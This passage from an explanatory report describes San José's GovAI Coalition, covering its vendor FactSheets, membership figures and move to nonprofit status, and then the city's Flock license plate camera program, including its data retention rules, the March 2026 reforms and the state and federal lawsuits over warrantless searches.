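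Royall proposes that governments agree on performance benchmarks for accuracy, security and transparency, have products tested against them and write the benchmarks into shared contracts. A vendor that passed could then sell to many cities at once. Test results would reduce governments' reliance on vendors' own claims more than the FactSheet does, but suitable tests don't yet exist for most government uses of AI.

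The coalition has started on the shared contracts. *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub* (Andrews, 2025) reports that an online collection of AI contracts has launched and that Royall is one of the leaders of the committee behind it. Kim and Kesari warn that when many governments reuse one contract, they also reuse its mistakes.

Some agencies may also face legal obstacles. In a GovAI Coalition Q&A document, someone from Portland, Oregon, said the city's procurement team had advised that vetting AI vendors can be illegal in Oregon because of laws on transparency and fairness to vendors. The coalition replied that it had heard everything from "this is necessary" to "this cannot be done". It thought the real issue was what an agency asks and how it gets the information, and invited Portland to discuss this in its committees.

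That reply doesn't settle the legal question, but putting the same questions to every bidder in an open competition seems easier to defend than approving favored companies beforehand. TriMet, which is also in Oregon, chaired the coalition's registry committee in 2024, so at least one agency in the state was comfortable taking part.

### From city project to nonprofit

By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 government agencies in several countries, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. Before the San José council's April 7 vote to make the coalition a nonprofit, Tawfik said that being a city initiative limited its ability to grow and raise money.

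A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the coalition's change into a nonprofit, Macasero reported in The Mercury News article *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*. San José has chaired the board, which has also included officials from agencies such as San Diego, Bellevue and TriMet. Under the new structure, government officials will still make up the board, but they will serve as individuals and no city will have a reserved seat. The board will choose an executive director to run daily operations.

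Tawfik expected the coalition to need about nine months to obtain federal nonprofit status, with an interim sponsor handling its finances until then. On that schedule, it would finish the transition around January 2027.

Under its new funding model, the coalition plans to raise money from paid events, training and private-sector sponsorships. The most likely sponsors include companies that want to sell AI to its members. Vendors can't sit on the board or join the procurement committee, but the coalition may still find it harder to publish an unflattering review of vendors' FactSheets if it depends on their money.

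### Members and users

The figure of 900 agencies is weak evidence of how many use the GovAI Coalition's tools. An agency can join by filling in a registration form, and the coalition invites members in its materials to borrow and edit the templates as they see fit.

In a survey at an April 2024 meeting, about 90 agencies said they had adopted or were adopting some of the materials. Slides from the GovAI Coalition (2024) show that 67 of the 91 agencies surveyed about AI policies were still researching or drafting theirs. Later that year, Gehami told SPUR that more than 100 agencies had adopted or were adopting the materials, a figure that also includes agencies that had not finished.

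Vendors have been slower to join. The coalition wanted 100 FactSheets in its registry by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025. In spring 2024 it had eight vendors with FactSheets, and by August 2025 the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported "50+" FactSheets and more than 850 member agencies. The registry therefore had about a quarter of the FactSheets it was meant to have, five months after the deadline. More vendors may use the form than the registry shows, because a vendor can complete a FactSheet for one city without submitting it to the coalition. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an estimate that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies use the form.

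The form has spread beyond San José. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* uses the same questions, and the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, distributes a copy as its *AI FactSheet* (2025).

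## What does Gehami think residents should be told, and what happened with the license plate cameras?

Gehami expects openness from the city as well as from its vendors. In the interview with UrbanLogiq, Gehami recommended consulting residents before rolling out a technology and being the first to tell them when a trial fails. Gehami said San José had recently run a pilot that didn't work well, and the city told residents so itself. Gehami reasons that residents will trust a city that reports its own failures.

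Gehami did not name the pilot. The interview probably took place before August 2025, because it describes the GovAI Coalition as having "over 600" agencies. In the preceding years, the city had been testing at least two detection systems. One used cameras on city vehicles to spot potholes and blocked bike lanes, but it entered a second phase in early 2025, so it is unlikely to be the pilot that failed. The other listened for gunshots, and the city's web page still describes it as a pilot. Neither is a clear match, so it is hard to check whether residents did hear the bad news from the city first.

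Gehami said there is "always a red line for AI" but declined to set one for everyone, since it will differ between communities. Gehami would start with uses that hardly anyone opposes, such as processing permits faster or working out where to put speed bumps. Starting there is sensible for a city new to AI, but it gives little guidance on controversial systems such as the license plate readers San José already had.

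### What the city publishes

Gehami told UrbanLogiq that San José based much of its early AI work on Amsterdam and its public inventory of algorithms. According to Civic Tech Field Guide (2024), an online directory of civic technology projects, San José has kept its own AI inventory since January 2023, six months before it issued its generative AI guidelines.

Residents can learn from an inventory that a system exists, but they need the Data Usage Protocol to find out what the city may do with it. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* web page includes full protocols and a form where residents can comment at any time.

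The December 2023 protocol for the road cameras allows the city to photograph potholes, graffiti, parking violations and abandoned vehicles. The city may not use the images to identify anyone or investigate immigration status, and within a month it must either delete them or blur the faces, addresses and license plates. The police may not actively monitor the cameras, but they can ask for stored footage, so a camera meant for potholes can also produce evidence. A resident could easily miss that exception. The city held community meetings on the project in February 2025, with slides in English, Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese, and released a status report that April.

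The gunshot protocol also requires the police to report the system's errors to the privacy officer by March 1 each year. The report must give how often the system mistook another noise for a gunshot and how often it missed a gunshot that someone reported to 911, with separate counts for each location. The privacy officer removes sensitive information, normally has 90 days to publish the report, and can also call for an audit. These figures are more than many vendors disclose on a FactSheet, and residents could use them to judge whether the system works in their own neighborhood.

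### Four cameras and a consultation

San José gets its license plate readers from Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta. The readers record a car's plate, make, model and distinguishing features such as bumper stickers, according to KQED (2024), the Bay Area public broadcaster. The software alerts the police when a car on a "hotlist" passes, and officers can search the stored records for any other car. City officials say the cameras have no facial recognition and do not photograph the inside of a car.

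The council approved a trial of four cameras at one intersection in September 2021, for just under $10,000. In November it voted unanimously to spend $250,000 in federal COVID relief money on more. Metro Silicon Valley reported that the city's Digital Privacy Advisory Task Force first heard of a contract with any camera company on March 3, 2022, about four months after the council had funded the expansion.

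Two weeks later Gehami told a council committee that the project had support from "a variety of stakeholders, especially from the Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce." Some task force members may have supported the cameras, but his summary left out a good deal of disagreement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, which had a representative on the task force, had written to the committee that it broadly opposed the cameras. Roxana Marachi, who had joined on behalf of the local NAACP, said that the report to the committee omitted members' serious questions. Two members eventually resigned in protest, according to the Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a federal lawsuit against the city.

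Gehami told UrbanLogiq that residents at first asked why the city was installing license plate cameras and whether it was "Big Brother". He said the city then paused to consult them before installing any more, and people began to suggest where the cameras should go.

Other evidence supports part of Gehami's account. Danny Garza, a resident of East San José for 65 years, told KQED in 2024 that people in the area had been asking for cameras for years because gunmen kept getting away. Dodge (2026), in *Why San José Leaders Embrace Flock While the Rest of the Bay*, criticizes the cameras but recalls that many residents supported them in 2024. If Garza's neighbors had wanted cameras for years, though, the consultation may have mostly identified existing supporters rather than persuaded new ones. Gehami gave no figures for how many people took part or changed their minds.

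Gehami's account and the task force members' complaint can both be true. The city may well have consulted residents before most of the cameras went up, but the council had already voted to buy more. Residents could influence the sites and the rules more easily than the decision to expand.

Their support still matters, since a camera a neighborhood asked for is easier to defend than one it never wanted. But a consultation only records the views of people who take part. The cameras also photograph commuters and visitors from other cities, and people who fear immigration enforcement may be reluctant to speak at a public meeting. And if the constitution requires a warrant, local support doesn't remove that requirement.

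### A year of everyone's movements

San José had 149 license plate cameras at the end of 2023, according to the Institute for Justice. Mayor Matt Mahan helped install the 235th in April 2024, and by early 2026 the city had 474, which news reports often round up to 500.

The police kept every record for a year, even when the car had no link to a crime. Many agencies delete such records after 30 days. In April 2024 Gehami told KQED, "When it has nothing to do with an investigation, a year is excessive." Gehami added that the police departments the city had spoken to saw no need for the data, and that the rule came entirely from how the city attorney's office interpreted the law.

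The city's explanations for the rule are hard to reconcile. In 2022 it told Metro Silicon Valley that state law required it to keep the data for a year, although the paper pointed out that a 2015 law lets each jurisdiction choose. Paul Joseph, the acting police chief in 2024, also indicated that the law required it and cited the city attorney's advice. But Nora Frimann, the city attorney at the time, said the period dated from a trial of earlier technology more than a decade before. "It just made sense to keep it for a year," she told KQED, adding that the council could change it.

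Flock also charged an extra $300 per camera each year for the long retention period, or about $142,000 a year for 474 cameras.

San José's contract with Flock gives the city ownership of its data, which is the first thing Gehami demands of vendors. It also lets Flock use anonymized and aggregated data indefinitely. In 2022 the city said this meant Flock could, for example, count San José's pictures but not look at them.

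Ownership didn't guarantee nearby Mountain View control over who saw its data. *San Jose PD Defends License Plate Cameras While Scaling Back Data Access*, a Mercury News article published by Government Technology, reports that an audit there found federal agencies had gained unauthorized access to one camera in 2024. They got in through a nationwide search setting that Flock had enabled. Flock maintains that its customers control who sees their data.

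### The case for the cameras

San José's police force is short of officers, and its leaders see the cameras as a way to do more with the staff they have. Mahan credited the cameras with nearly 200 arrests in 2023 and the recovery of stolen vehicles worth $2 million. Joseph, now the permanent chief, has credited them with quick arrests after the shooting of three people at a mall, the abduction of a teenage girl and the killing of a 17-year-old boy. He also told the council that the cameras help officers find at-risk missing people and help detectives solve more cases.

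These are serious crimes, and a record of which cars were nearby obviously helps solve them. The program's overall effect is harder to judge, because the police declined to give KQED a specific measure of its success, and a count of arrests doesn't show how many suspects they would have caught anyway. In purely financial terms, the cameras look reasonable. At the plaintiffs' figure of $2,800 each, the 149 cameras San José had in late 2023 cost about $417,000 a year, much less than the value of the recovered cars.

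Critics object mainly to the number of innocent people in the database. Nick Hidalgo, an ACLU attorney, found from 2022 data that more than 99.99% of scanned plates matched no hotlist. The Institute for Justice says about 0.25% of photographs triggered an alert in 2024, which is at least 25 times the rate Hidalgo found. On either figure, nearly all the records concern people the police weren't looking for. These records can still help, because officers often learn which car they want only after a crime. That is a reason to keep them for a while, but not for as long as a year.

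### The new limits of March 2026

Public opinion shifted in 2025, Dodge recalls, after the news site 404 Media reported that U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Flock data to track immigrants. In late February 2026 Joseph asked the council to shorten the retention period and restrict where cameras could go. On March 10, as San José Spotlight reported, the council voted unanimously for a set of new rules:

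- The police normally delete records after 30 days.
- Cameras may not stand outside places of worship, consulates, abortion clinics or health centers that offer gender-affirming care.
- Outside agencies that want to search the data must give a case number and the type of crime.
- A command-level officer must approve any request from an agency that has no data-sharing agreement with San José.

The 30-day rule addressed the objection Gehami had raised almost two years earlier. The news reports attribute the proposal to Joseph, who was responding to public concern, and do not mention Gehami.

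The Institute for Justice calls the reforms symbolic because keeping records for thirty days is Flock's default and, according to the complaint, the police concluded that the ban on sensitive locations did not require them to move any cameras. The criticism of the ban is fair, although the ban still restricts future sites. The criticism of the thirty-day limit is less convincing, because deleting eleven-twelfths of the stored records greatly reduces what a hacker or a dishonest officer could find. Hidalgo said the changes were encouraging but still wanted the police to get a warrant before each search.

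The council also told city staff to look into other vendors. Councilmember Peter Ortiz wanted to drop Flock immediately but doubted there were enough votes. The contract was due to run until June, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026), and San José was still using Flock's cameras in November 2026.

Among other Bay Area cities, Mountain View and Los Altos Hills ended their contracts with Flock, Santa Cruz stopped using the cameras, and Oakland approved a two-year, $2.25 million contract in December 2025. This is close to what Gehami described, where each community sets its own limits. But San José's cameras still record drivers who come from Mountain View, and by the plaintiffs' count nearly 300 other Flock customers can search San José's records.

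### The lawsuits

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued the city. ACLU of Northern California's *SIREN v. City of San Jose* describes a state lawsuit about searches of the records. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, objects to the city collecting and keeping the records, as well as to the searches.

| | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | November 2025 | April 15, 2026 |
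| Plaintiffs | Two nonprofits: the Services, Immigrant Rights and Education Network (SIREN) and the California chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR) | Three San José residents, who want to represent other drivers in a class action |
| Legal grounds | The California Constitution's right to privacy and ban on unreasonable searches | The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches |
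| Order sought | An end to searches without a warrant | Deletion within 24 hours unless the police have a warrant or a recognized exception applies |
| Status | Dismissed October 2, 2026; the plaintiffs are appealing | Pending in October 2026 |

The nonprofits represent some of the people a consultation is most likely to miss. In San Jose Inside's *Lawsuit Challenges San Jose’s License Plate Surveillance Cams*, Zahra Billoo of CAIR said that knowing the police can track them without cause is "chilling" for Muslims and anyone who has experienced profiling.

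The federal complaint has the most detailed figures. Its lawyers cite city data showing that the cameras took more than 360 million photographs in 2024. They also state that users searched the database nearly 2.5 million times between July 1 and December 9, 2025, or more than 15,000 times a day. San José police made only about 130,000 of those searches. If both numbers are right, outside agencies made roughly 95% of the searches, so San José's rules for its own officers cover a small share of them. In an opinion article supporting the state case, Tran, Wang and Pinsof (2026) count about 700 searches a day by San José police, which is broadly consistent with the federal complaint.

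The two sides also disagree about federal access. The complaint lists 20 cases in which California police reportedly searched San José's data on behalf of federal agencies, and more than a dozen other searches that mentioned immigration agencies. The police acknowledge that such terms appear in outside agencies' searches but say they found no evidence that anyone shared the data with immigration officials. They have since turned off a federal sharing setting and added reminders about the law. State law bars police from giving these records to federal agencies for any purpose, so sharing them could still have broken the law even if Joseph is right that nobody used the data for immigration enforcement.

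Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the state case. KQED's *South Bay Judge Rules San José’s Flock Cameras Don’t Invade Privacy* reports that he relied on a 2024 appeals court decision about street cameras in San Diego. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) summarizes that decision as finding that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. City Attorney Susana Alcala Wood welcomed El-Hajj's ruling as confirmation that the city's use and oversight of the cameras meet constitutional standards.

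The title of *Order After Hearing* (2026), the copy of the ruling that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) posted, shows that the judge was deciding a demurrer. A demurrer is an early challenge to whether a claim could succeed even if the alleged facts were true. A dismissal at that stage is a legal victory for the city, but it doesn't establish whether the plaintiffs' figures are accurate or how well the city's safeguards work.

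EFF and the ACLU represent the nonprofits. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, argue that the judge ignored U.S. Supreme Court decisions on how invasive it is to combine data about a person over time. The city argues that the readers are legally no different from ordinary surveillance cameras. Anyone on a corner can see one car go by, but the plaintiffs argue that hundreds of sightings together show where someone works, worships and sees a doctor. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reported on November 25 that the groups were appealing.

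The federal plaintiffs make a similar argument based on Supreme Court rulings that require a warrant for GPS tracking and for a cellphone's location history. They simulated more than 50,000 drives in San José to show that the cameras can track people this way. They report that the cameras could capture the "vast majority" of the routes and that most of those passed at least two cameras, but they give no exact percentages.

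In another case, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the Fourth Amendment required an officer to get a warrant before searching Flock's nationwide license plate database, Gougherty (2026) reported in October in *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*. Flock expects a higher court to overturn the decision, according to Constantin (2026) in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*. The ruling doesn't bind the court in San José, but the plaintiffs there can cite it. Michael Soyfer, one of their lawyers, told Menconi that the ultimate goal is a Supreme Court ruling.
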